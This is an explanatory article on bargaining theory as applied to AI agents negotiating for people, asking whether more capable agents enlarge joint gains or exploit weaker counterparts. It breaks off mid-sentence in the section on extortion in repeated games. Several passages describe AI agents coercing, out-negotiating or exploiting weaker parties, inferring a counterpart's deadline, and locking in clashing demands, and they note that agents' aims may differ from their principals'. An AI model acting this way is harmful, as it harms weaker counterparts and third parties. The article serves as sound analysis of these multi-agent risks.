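# Whether capable AI agents reach efficient agreements or exploit weaker parties

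## What efficient agreement and exploitation mean

In bargaining, parties who could gain from an agreement settle which agreement to make. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, have begun to bargain for people and firms. The person or firm an agent represents, its principal, wants a deal worth having and a good share of its value. A more capable agent could find terms that leave both sides better off than a less capable agent would have, or persuade a weaker counterpart to give up more. It could also do both in the same negotiation.

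In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ask whether a more capable agent enlarges the joint gain or takes an unfair share of it from weaker counterparts. The question is already practical. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of automated procurement, separately examines whether delegated negotiators create value, whether they divide it predictably and whether they avoid contracts that lose money for one party. In Project Deal, a marketplace experiment, stronger and weaker agents bargained for real people. Negotiation researchers have long distinguished "creating" value from "claiming" it, and *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) lists this distinction among the ideas that work on AI negotiators had not yet properly incorporated. The distinction leaves out the absolute amount the weaker party ends up with, which can be higher when that party gets a small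 share of a large gain than when it gets a large share of a small one.

### How the question reached AI research

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field of research that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They thought that machine learning had put too much effort into games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Such games are rare. Two players with two moves each can face 144 distinct games, if one looks only at how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. Yet by a rough count, 10 to 15% of multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Bargaining is one of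 the many "mixed-motive" situations between pure conflict and pure common interest, since both parties want a deal but disagree about which one.

Dafoe and colleagues sorted the abilities that cooperation needs into four kinds. The first is understanding. For example, two researchers may be choosing a topic. One is happy with either as long as they work together, but the other strongly prefers one. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this, he may pick the wrong topic and both lose. The second is communication, which would solve the researchers' problem. It also lets two hunters agree to go after a stag when each would otherwise settle for a hare alone. The third is commitment, which helps when people have little reason to believe what others say they will do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who can credibly bind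 himself to go straight leaves the other no sensible choice except to swerve. The fourth is institutions, which are sets of rules, from informal norms to contract law, that change the game people are playing.

In the Chicken example, the ability to commit both prevents a crash and makes the outcome unequal. A crash gives both drivers 0. If both swerve, each gets 1. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they get 1.5 and 0.5. Compared with a crash, one driver's commitment to going straight therefore raises the total payoff by 2, and that driver gets three quarters of the gain.

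Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as getting something from another through threats or force, and point out that each of the cooperative abilities can serve it. Knowing what others want helps an agent find a deal they will like, but also helps it find where they are vulnerable. Learning to make honest messages believable teaches it something about making dishonest ones believable too. If it can make credible promises, it can probably also make credible threats.

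They still conjectured that large and widely shared increases in cooperative ability do good on balance. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel when both sides have them, much as two chess players who both train barely change their odds against each other, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They think this applies most to coercion that only transfers wealth. For coercion that destroys things, they rely on deterrence, with nuclear weapons as the example, but one historical case seems a thin basis for a general rule. More importantly, the argument requires both sides to improve, because one side's gains in coercive skill don't cancel if the other side makes none.

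Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of failure in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome they would all have preferred; and collusion, where agents, such as rival sellers, cooperate when we would rather they competed. They expect miscoordination to fade as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they are less hopeful about bargaining. A negotiator who doesn't know how much the other side would accept has to weigh a better price against the risk of a refusal, and sometimes two reasonable demands are incompatible. This trade-off comes from the parties' incentives, so general progress in AI may not remove it.

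Conflict in this sense means waste, so a lopsided deal that wastes nothing does not count. Hammond and colleagues discuss lopsidedness separately, as "agentic inequality". They suggest that people with stronger agents, or more of them, might find it easier to persuade, out-negotiate or exploit people with weaker ones. Part of their reasoning is that some newer systems do better when they use more computation on a task, so a principal who pays more at the point of use may get a better negotiator. They offer this as a forecast, not a measured result.

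### The terms of a bargain

A bargaining problem consists of the agreements open to the parties and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. Call the parties A and B, their payoffs from an agreement a and b, and their payoffs without one dA and dB. The surplus is the total gain from the deal:

S = (a − dA) + (b − dB)

B's surplus share is its gain divided by the total gain, (b − dB) / S. Adding the gains only makes sense if both parties' payoffs are in the same unit. That unit can be money, but in most experiments it is the points that researchers assign to each outcome.

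A party with a better disagreement point, or outside option, can refuse more offers without ending up worse off. In a sale, the outside option sets the reservation price, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to none. If the seller would accept anything above 60 and the buyer would pay anything up to 100, the surplus from a sale is 40, and the price determines only how they split it.

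A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no such change is possible. Parties can reach an agreement that is inefficient. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, pairs of language models reached a deal in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, but they haggled for so long that the delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the best attainable surplus.

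All these quantities count only the parties to the agreement. If two petrol stations keep their prices high, the arrangement is efficient from their point of view, but drivers pay for the surplus they share. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence from Germany that the spread of pricing algorithms raised petrol stations' margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Efficiency leaves the division open, and for that one needs some idea of fairness. The one that economists use most is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. Among the agreements that leave neither party below its disagreement point, it picks the one that maximises the product of the gains:

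(a − dA) × (b − dB)

Nash derived this formula from four requirements. No other agreement should make one party better off without making the other worse off. The solution should treat parties in identical positions identically. It should not depend on the scale used to measure either party's payoff. Removing an agreement the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice. A product is zero when either factor is zero, so the rule never leaves one party with no gain when some agreement would benefit both. If the parties can also pay each other, they split the surplus S equally, because if A gains g and B gains S − g, the product g × (S − g) is largest at g = S/2.

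### An example with two items

Suppose A and B have to divide two items, X and Y, and can't split either one. A values X at 8 and Y at 2. B values X at 3 and Y at 7. Without a deal, both get 0. The table lists five agreements they might reach.

| Agreement | A's payoff | B's payoff | Surplus | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets Y, B gets X | 2 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| A gets X, B gets Y (the swap) | 8 | 7 | 15 | 47% |
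| A gets both items | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| The swap, and B pays A 3 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 27% |
| The swap, and B pays A 6 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 7% |

In the first agreement, each party holds the item that the other values more. Swapping the items is a Pareto improvement, from (2, 3) to (8, 7).

Giving A everything yields (10, 0). If the parties can trade only the items, this is also Pareto efficient, since anything B receives has to come from A. An efficient outcome can therefore be grossly unequal, and it need not have the largest total surplus. If the parties can also pay each other, (10, 0) is no longer efficient, because A could sell Y to B for 3 and reach (11, 4), which both prefer. The efficient outcomes are then those that give each item to the party that values it more, and all of them are worth 15 in total. Every division of that 15 is efficient, including (14, 1), so efficiency does not determine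 how the parties should divide it.

What B cares about is its payoff. With a disagreement point of zero, that payoff is simply B's share multiplied by the surplus. This gives a test for whether a weaker party gains from the other side's capability: it gains only if the surplus grows proportionally more than its share shrinks. If the surplus goes from S0 to S1 and B's share from s0 to s1, B comes out ahead exactly when

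S1 / S0 > s0 / s1

Suppose the parties start at (2, 3), and A's agent becomes able to spot the better allocation and to press for a payment. The surplus triples from 5 to 15, so B breaks even if its share falls from 60% to 20%, which happens when B pays 4. At (14, 1), B's share is 7% and B is worse off than at the start by 2. At (11, 4), B's share is 27% and B is better off by 1. B's share falls and the surplus triples in both outcomes, so neither measure alone can show that B loses in the first and gains in the second.

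The comparison has to use ratios. If the surplus rises by 50% and B's share falls by 40%, B's payoff falls by a tenth, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, even though the percentage rise is larger than the percentage fall.

The test also assumes that the disagreement point is fixed, but a capable agent may be able to move it. Suppose A finds a way to reduce B's payoff by 4 if the talks fail. The disagreement point is now (0, −4), so the surplus from the swap, as defined above, rises from 15 to 19 even though the items are worth no more than before. With payments allowed, the Nash solution moves from (7.5, 7.5) to (9.5, 5.5). B still gets half of the surplus but is worse off by 2. This is one way in which the coercion that Dafoe and colleagues worried about could be mistaken for value creation unless B's absolute payoff is also checked.

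### Why the baseline decides what counts as exploitation

Exploitation here means that one party takes more than its share under a stated fairness baseline, at the other's expense, so the term has no definite meaning until someone states the baseline.

In the (11, 4) deal, A takes 3.5 too much by the standard of the Nash solution with payments, which is (7.5, 7.5). But B gets 1 more than in (2, 3), the deal the two would have struck if A had been no cleverer, so by that standard B has no obvious complaint. Judged only by their totals, (11, 4) and (14, 1) are both as good as (7.5, 7.5), because all three sum to 15.

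The disagreement point matters just as much. Suppose A had owned Y and B had owned X before they met. Either could then walk away and keep what it had, so the disagreement point would be (2, 3) instead of (0, 0). B would never agree to (14, 1), and the Nash solution would be (7, 8), slightly in B's favour.

Reasonable people may not agree on a single rule for judging outcomes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) explains why by comparing several welfare functions, which are formulas that score an outcome by what everyone gets from it. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs, the egalitarian one looks only at the worst-off party, and the Nash function multiplies the payoffs. Some outcomes score badly on all of them. If the efficient options are (15, 10) and (1, 11), every function that treats the parties impartially ranks the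 first at least as high as the second, so a negotiator who holds out for the second is being unreasonable by any of these standards. In other cases the rankings disagree. For example, two parties who cannot pay each other might have (6, 6) as their best available deal until abler negotiators discover that (10, 5) is also possible. The new deal is better under the utilitarian and Nash functions, because the sum rises from 12 to 15 and the product from 36 to 50, but worse under the egalitarian function. If the parties switch, A gains 4 and B loses 1, and whether A has exploited B depends on which function is used. A change can therefore count as an improvement under a Nash baseline even though it leaves the weaker party worse off in absolute terms.

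Such differences can make the negotiation itself fail. Two companies might train their negotiators separately, each using a rule it sincerely considers fair, and the negotiators might then fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement and produced such failures in small simulated games. Agents that could switch between rules cooperated considerably more often. But an agent willing to accept several ideas of fairness gives its counterpart a reason to insist on whichever one favors the counterpart most. Stastny and colleagues regard this tension between avoiding exploitation and cooperating robustly as fundamental.

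### Shared ability and the gap between agents

"More capable agents" can mean two different things, and the two-item example shows why it is a mistake to treat them as the same. One is an increase in shared ability, which is the case the chess argument covers. If two weak agents reach the deal (2, 3), two strong agents in their place would notice that each side holds the wrong item and swap. Since neither is better at haggling, they would probably end up near (8, 7), which more than doubles B's payoff.

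Suppose instead that only A gets a strong agent. The swap may still happen, because one clever party can be enough to propose it. But A's agent can now out-argue B's, and the payment from B could be anything from nothing to nearly 7. The change is in the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the two agents. Whether B benefits from this gap depends on whether the payment stays below 4. The definitions don't determine the payment, so answering that question takes theory about bargaining power, or experiments.

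Even equal increases in skill may not cancel out perfectly. The same increase might be worth more to one side than to the other, because buyers and sellers, or first and second movers, can be in quite different positions.

When a researcher puts a stronger model in one seat and leaves the other unchanged, the pair's average ability rises and the gap between the two models widens. If the surplus then grows and the weaker side's share falls, it isn't clear which change caused which result. A cleaner design pairs weak with weak and strong with strong, then runs the unequal pairing with the stronger model in each seat in turn. Comparing the two equal pairs shows the effect of shared ability. Comparing the weak model's payoff against a strong opponent with its payoff against a weak one shows whether facing the stronger opponent leaves it worse off.

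A principal with a weak agent would also want to know how much it would gain by upgrading after the other side has. Suppose two strong agents would reach (8, 7). If a strong A leaves a weak B at (11, 4), A's upgrade has already helped B by 1, and B would gain another 3 by upgrading. If a strong A leaves B at (14, 1), B has lost 2 and would gain 6 by upgrading. The harder the strong agent presses, the more the other side would gain from a better agent, but this is of little use to a principal who can't afford one.

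## How patience, private information and commitment shape a bargain

Economists' best-known reason for expecting efficient bargains comes from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which considers a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. Adding a third steer raises the yearly crop loss from 3 tons to 6, and a ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of damage a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it. Keeping it would mean giving up that payment, so he still keeps it only if it earns him more than $3. The herd is the same size under both laws, and no other size would produce more value from meat and crops together.

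The argument assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase himself thought very unrealistic. People have to find whoever they need to deal with, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than the surplus from a deal, the deal doesn't happen.

AI agents could make much of this work easier. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. It could, for example, start haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) extends the idea to disputes that nobody bargains over today. In one of its examples, a delivery truck's agent pays the agents of a street's residents for the diesel fumes, or takes another route if that is cheaper. A neighbour in labour who needs the road to reach the hospital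 pays nothing. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, wrote that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of coordination.

None of this determines who gets the surplus. Coase described a strip of farmland that isn't worth planting because the crop would cost $11 to grow and sell for $10. But if cattle would trample the whole crop, a cattle-raiser who is liable for damage would owe the farmer $10. Planting the strip would then cost the farmer $1 and the cattle-raiser $10, so the farmer can ask for money to leave it bare. Coase wrote that the size of the payment depends on the "shrewdness" of the two as bargainers.

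In the terms of the two-item example, the farmer has worsened the cattle-raiser's disagreement point without creating any value. Coase treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries because he was interested in how people use the land, and the strip stays bare either way. But a shrewder agent would change the payment.

The starting rights also matter, since either the cattle-raiser or the farmer pays, depending on the law. Krier accepts that these rights determine who ends up richer, and adds that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs cash now. He suggests public funding for basic agents so that everyone can take part. Shahidi and colleagues likewise say that greater efficiency doesn't determine who benefits. They are also unsure that efficiency will improve, because firms may make their prices harder to compare, and agents that apply for jobs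 with almost no effort may overwhelm employers with applications.

Farrell (1987) writes in *Information and the Coase Theorem* that some economists regard Coase's conclusion as a tautology: if people negotiate efficiently, the outcome is efficient. Farrell thought the theorem matters only if efficient negotiation is likely. So even if AI agents can negotiate at little or no cost, one still has to ask whether they would waste some of the surplus or divide it very unequally.

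### Patience

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player accepts or refuses, and after a refusal they swap roles for the next round. Each player values a slice less the later it arrives, and that player's discount factor measures how much less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a slice received one round later is worth 90% as much as the same slice now.

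Call the first proposer's discount factor d1 and the responder's d2. Let x be the share that the first player keeps whenever it proposes, and y the share that the second player keeps whenever it proposes. If the second player refuses an offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth d2·y to it now. The first player therefore offers exactly d2·y and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − d2·y

By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x. Substituting this into the first equation gives

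x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

When both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53% of the pie, and the responder gets 47%. If the responder is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.6, the first proposer gets 0.4/0.46, or 87%, and the responder gets 13%. The responder accepts the first offer in both cases, so nothing is lost to delay and patience affects only how the pie is divided.

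Being patient matters much more here than going first. If the impatient player makes the first proposal, it gets only 22%.

Faster agents would further shrink the advantage of going first. If each round took a tenth of the time, a discount factor of 0.9 per round would become about 0.99, and two equally patient players would split the pie almost exactly in half. But the player facing an impatient responder would still get 83%, because speed doesn't change how much each side minds waiting for a given length of time.

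It therefore matters whether a bargain depends on the agent's patience or the user's. Shahidi and colleagues note that classic bargaining models assume people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce, whereas an agent runs short of computing power before it runs short of time. Delegation could help someone who used to give in because haggling was tiring, but it does much less for a tenant who has to move by Friday. His agent can bargain all night, but he will still be homeless on Saturday if it hasn't reached a deal, and a capable counterpart might infer his deadline from how his agent bargains.

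Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each player a fixed amount. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it gets the entire pie. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost. Suppose the pie is worth 100, A proposes first, and each round costs A 1 and B 2. If B refuses A's opening offer, B has to offer A at least 99 in the next round, because A could wait one more round at a cost of 1 and then take everything. B would be left with 1 after spending 2 to get there, so it may as well accept nothing now. This version may fit AI agents better than the first one if their principals pay for the computing used in each round. A principal with slightly cheaper computing is unlikely to take everything, but cheaper computing could still be a source of bargaining power, even between two copies of the same model.

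People don't bargain quite as these formulas predict. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the outcome. The researchers could explain how far the opening proposals strayed from the prediction only by allowing for a tendency to refuse unfair offers. An agent without that tendency would be easier to exploit. In experiments with language models, the patience that researchers write into an agent's prompt does drive the division of the surplus.

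Patient players can still be slow to agree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs during the talks depend on what they do in the meantime, much as a union can strike or keep working while it negotiates. Sufficiently patient players can then delay agreement wastefully, even though both are fully rational and know everything relevant about each other. Making both agents more patient could therefore make some negotiations less efficient.

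### Private information

In Rubinstein's model, each player knows how much there is to divide and how much the other minds waiting. But a seller usually doesn't know the most a buyer would pay, and the buyer doesn't know the least the seller would take.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this ignorance has a cost that no bargaining procedure can remove. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object, under these conditions:

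- Each party knows its own reservation price but not the other's, and the two prices are statistically independent.
- The possible prices overlap, so it isn't certain in advance whether a sale would benefit both.
- Either party can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money.
- Each party cares about the object and about money in a simple additive way, so that an extra pound is worth the same to it whatever else happens.

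Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that the object is sold if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Suppose a rule has both parties state their reservation prices. If the buyer's is higher, the buyer pays the seller's stated price and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither can gain by lying, because neither party's statement affects the price it faces, so every worthwhile sale happens. But if the seller's price is 40 and the buyer's is 60, the rule collects 40 and pays out 60. Somebody else has to provide the missing 20, which is the whole surplus. The theorem implies that every other fully efficient rule also needs a subsidy.

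In a standard example, the seller's and the buyer's reservation prices are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average surplus across all pairs would be 16.7, counting as zero the half that have no reason to trade.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple procedure for such a sale, in which both parties submit sealed offers. In the usual version, if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Each party has a reason to shade its offer, meaning that the seller asks for more than her reservation price and the buyer bids less than his. Shading improves the price when the sale goes through but risks losing the sale. In the equilibrium where offers rise in a straight line with the true prices, a seller with reservation price c and a buyer with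 reservation price v make these offers:

ask = 25 + (2/3)·c

bid = 8⅓ + (2/3)·v

A seller who values the item at 40 therefore asks for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 bids about 48. They fail to trade, although a sale would have created a surplus of 20. In general, a buyer and seller trade only if the surplus is at least 25.

If t is the surplus as a fraction of 100, its probability density for positive t is 1 − t, so the average available surplus is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The parties capture only the integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. That is 27/32, or about 84%, of the available surplus, so they lose about 16%. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain. In this example, no unsubsidised procedure can do better on average.

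Cleverer agents could not talk their way out of the problem, because the theorem already assumes that both parties are as clever as they could be. However long the agents talk, the result is some rule that takes the two reservation prices and determines whether a sale happens and at what price. If a seller with a reservation price of 40 does better under that rule by acting as if it were 50, a capable agent will act that way. Every unsubsidised rule that would be efficient under honest behaviour gives someone a reason to misrepresent their reservation price.

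This kind of ability can reduce the surplus. The table shows gains in the uniform example, averaged over all pairs, including those that don't trade. The first three rows use the sealed-offer procedure. In the second row, the seller shades her offer by the most profitable amount against a buyer who always bids his true reservation price.

| Situation | Joint gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
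| Both make honest offers | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Only the seller shades | 14.8 | 11.1 | 3.7 |
| Both shade | 14.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| The seller knows the buyer's reservation price and sets the price | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| The price is always 50 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

If both sides start with honest agents and the seller switches to a strategic one, the buyer loses more than half of his gain and the joint gain shrinks. If the buyer then switches to an equally strategic agent, he recovers most of his loss, but the joint gain falls a little further. Both sides end up worse off than when both agents were honest. Greater ability on both sides therefore lowers the joint gain here, at least if the agents use it to shade their offers.

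In the fourth row, the seller's agent has a different skill, which is inferring what the buyer would pay. It never loses a worthwhile sale, so the outcome is fully efficient, but it can take the entire surplus and leave the buyer with no gain. With a fixed price, neither side can profit from skill in haggling. The joint gain is lower, but the buyer does better than an honest buyer does against a shading seller.

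McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that trading at a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Private information therefore does limited damage in many ordinary markets. It need not do any if the ranges of costs and values don't overlap. For example, if every seller would accept 40 and every buyer would pay 60, they can always trade at a fixed price of 50.

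Other exceptions come from relaxing the remaining conditions. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites results showing that trade can be efficient if the parties' information is correlated or if they can trade continuous quantities instead of a single object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that it can also be efficient when the parties don't value money in the simple additive way. Many real negotiations fall under at least one of these exceptions. A supply contract, for instance, covers quantities and delivery dates as well as a price. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that capability alone makes bargaining efficient, but it doesn't apply to every negotiation.

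In *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, McKelvey and Page (2000) compared bargaining between two people with and without private information. Bargaining was significantly less efficient when information was private, and it frequently broke down, which Coase's argument doesn't predict. A generalised version of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem explained the results better.

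One of Krier's proposals has the same difficulty. To prevent a homeowner from demanding an absurd sum before letting a development go ahead, he suggests that homeowners each privately tell a program the least they would accept, and that the program turn these figures into one offer at a common price. He thinks nobody would gain by exaggerating. But if everyone has to agree, the price must be high enough for the most reluctant homeowner, who can therefore raise it by exaggerating. Since nobody knows in advance who that will be, everyone has some reason to inflate their figure.

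Cheap, tireless agents may also not make bargaining as smooth as hoped. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* describes a model in which parties who expect large gains settle before those who expect small ones, so a party can hold out to show that it doesn't need the deal very much. If agents lose almost nothing by waiting, a short delay shows very little, and they may have to wait longer to convince each other.

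Being able to prove their principals' reservation prices would change the bargain more than being cleverer would. Both agents could submit their proofs to a program that completes every worthwhile sale at the midpoint of the two prices, which gives the first row of the table. Without such a program, disclosure is risky, because a seller who sees proof that the buyer would pay 60 may ask for 59.

When people can prove their private information, they can come under pressure to disclose it. A buyer with a low reservation price wants to prove it to support a low bid. Once such buyers have done so, a seller can take silence as a sign that a buyer would pay more. Buyers with the next-lowest reservation prices then have a reason to prove theirs too, and the process can continue until almost everyone has disclosed. This may help the parties find every worthwhile sale, but it can leave buyers exposed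 to a seller who bargains harder.

Such proofs may not be possible. A program can verify the limit that a principal gave his agent, but a buyer who would pay 60 can set the limit at 50. The understatement then comes from the principal instead of the agent, and the original problem remains. Disclosure works best when the reservation price depends on something that others can check, such as a rival offer or a production cost.

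### Commitment

Even parties who know everything relevant about each other can fail to agree if they can commit to demands in advance. Suppose two agents have to split 100, and each can commit to accepting no less than 60. If both commit, their demands are incompatible and both get 0. If only one does, the other gives in and takes 40. If neither does, they split equally.

| | B commits | B does not commit |
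|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A does not commit** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If B commits with probability p, A expects 60(1 − p) from committing and 50(1 − p) + 40p from staying flexible, so committing is better only if p is below 0.2. The game has three equilibria. In the first, A commits and B gives in. In the second, B commits and A gives in. In the third, each commits with probability 0.2, so both commit 4% of the time and each gets 48 on average. Each would get 50 if neither could commit.

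If only A can commit, A gets 60 and B gets 40. Nothing is wasted, but B gets 10 less than in an equal split. One-sided commitment therefore changes how the total is divided. If both sides can commit, they can lock in incompatible demands and shrink the total, either out of greed or because they have different ideas of fairness.

As in the game of Chicken, an agent that visibly commits first can make the other give in, so each wants to be first. More capable agents might commit faster or more believably. But if they race, both might commit before either has seen what the other did.

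Some models give less worrying results. Rasmusen models a split in which tougher bargaining raises the risk of a breakdown. The party with the larger share has more to lose and so less reason to be tough, which pulls the parties towards an equal division. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let Rubinstein's players commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share they claim. This reverses the advantage of going first. With both discount factors at 0.9 and almost no cost of commitment, the first proposer gets 47% in a long negotiation instead of 53%. In these models the result depends on what a commitment costs and on whether a clash is certain to end the talks, so commitment doesn't always reward the most aggressive agent.

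### Why rational parties end up in conflict

The political scientist James Fearon studied the same puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), where he asked why states fight when a peaceful settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each would win a war half the time, and a war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each on average, so both would prefer any split between 40/60 and 60/40.

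Fearon's first explanation was private information. A state may know that it is stronger than it looks, but its rival can't take its word for it, because a weak state would say the same. The second was that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A will be much stronger next year, with a 90% chance of winning. B would then expect nothing from a war after paying its costs, and A could refuse any deal that gave B more than 20. If A can't bind itself to today's terms, B may prefer to fight now for an expected 40. Fearon also considered disputes over things the parties can't divide, but thought this explanation less convincing, because the parties can usually draw lots or compensate the loser, provided they can trust each other to honour the result.

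The second explanation concerns a lack of commitment, whereas the problem in the 60/40 game is that the agents can commit too well. A more capable agent might be able to prove how it will behave next year, which could give B the assurance it needs, but the agent could also use this ability to lock in a demand for 60.

Krier acknowledges a version of Fearon's second problem. A government can't easily commit to leaving a bargain alone, because no higher authority will enforce that commitment. He hopes public records and automated audits would make broken promises politically damaging, but that is a much weaker safeguard than a contract a court can enforce.

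Critics object that Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor, although a leader may gain from a war that harms ordinary people. AI agents raise a similar problem if their aims differ from those of their principals. Private information is also a poor explanation for long wars, since years of fighting should show each side how strong the other is. The account explains how rational parties could end up fighting, but not how often each cause is responsible, which matters for judging whether more capable agents would fight less.

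### A model of bargaining between advanced AI systems

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni tried to describe bargaining between parties that can make commitments people cannot. He works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. In his model, two agents first choose programs to bargain for them. Each program specifies what its agent will demand and a fallback if the talks fail, and both the demand and the fallback can depend on the other agent's program. The bargaining phase begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. It ends when the programs agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones.

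A program can therefore do more than insist on 60. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50% and fights if they disagree. It takes the whole surplus from a program that always gives in, but splits the surplus equally with one that also insists on half. When the other side can read an agent's program, the agent therefore needs a firm minimum to protect itself from exploitation.

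Before settling on a program, an agent can make partial commitments, spend time preparing, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Choosing ignorance can make sense. If Bob commits to a high demand to pressure Alice, he needs her to find out about it. Alice can try to remove his incentive by showing him that she won't look until she has made her own commitment. The danger is that Bob may do the same.

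DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's. This matters a lot in the 60/40 game, where the third equilibrium requires each agent to believe correctly that the other commits 20% of the time. If both instead believe the figure is 10%, both commit and both get 0. Agents from different developers may have had no chance to learn what to expect from each other, so such mistakes seem possible even if each agent reasons well from its own beliefs.

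The model's main weakness is how much it simplifies. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information. It includes only two agents, so reputation plays no explicit part, and it leaves out developers' decisions about how cooperative to make their systems. DiGiovanni acknowledges these simplifications. He doubts that private information or less credible commitments would change which remedies look most promising, but he gives no argument for this in the post. It would be premature to rely on that judgment, given how much private information changes the results for a simple sale. The model also doesn't estimate how likely conflict is.

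Another objection, from a commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, is that incompatible commitments could destroy only part of what the two sides are bargaining over. If each side commits to taking 51%, each might punish the other only in proportion to the shortfall. In the commenter's example, both end up with 47%, so they lose only 6% of the total.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Making a clash less harmful can leave both agents worse off, because they may clash much more often. Suppose that two agents who both insist on 60 now get 30 each instead of 0. Committing is then less risky, and it is the better choice whenever the other side commits with probability below 0.5. In the equilibrium where both agents sometimes commit, each does so half the time. They clash in a quarter of all cases, and each gets 45 on average, down from 48.

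Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They considered principals who have representatives play a game for them and can't predict how the representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game. In the example, the agents would have to keep bargaining as if a clash still gave them 0, even though each principal would now receive 30. They would then still commit 20% of the time, and each principal would get 49.2 on average instead of 48.

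Agents might limit the harm from threats through what researchers call a surrogate goal. A developer trains an agent to treat some harmless loss as if it were as bad as a real one, so that others threaten the harmless target instead of the real one. DiGiovanni also mentions software that keeps an agent's original demands separate from a conditional agreement to renegotiate if those demands clash with another agent's. Greater capability could help with both methods, because they require agents to show convincingly how they will behave.

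The guarantee depends on the agents' behaviour staying the same. An agent that knows its principal will get 30 after a clash may behave differently, and the result can then be the 45 above. Even if the agents don't change, a principal might choose a more aggressive agent because clashes now do less harm. So the arrangement has to stop principals from exploiting it before the bargaining starts.

The parties also have to agree on which improvement to adopt. After a clash, 30 each is better for both than 0, but so is 40 for A and 20 for B. A would prefer the second arrangement and could hold out for it, so this negotiation could also fail. If they settle on 30 each, the change helps only when both commit, and an agent that gives in to a lone committer still gets 40.

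## Extortion and opponent shaping in repeated games

In the 60/40 game, each agent has one chance to commit and the other has one chance to respond. Agents that interact repeatedly can also reward or punish what the other did last time. Researchers usually study this in the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the most common payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. Over many rounds, players can sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move.

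Mutual defection is the disagreement point, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round. Full cooperation creates a surplus of 4 per round, which the players split equally.

### How extortion works

After decades of research on this game, William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) found that one player can control how the two scores relate, whatever the other player does. If P is the payoff of mutual defection, the player can enforce

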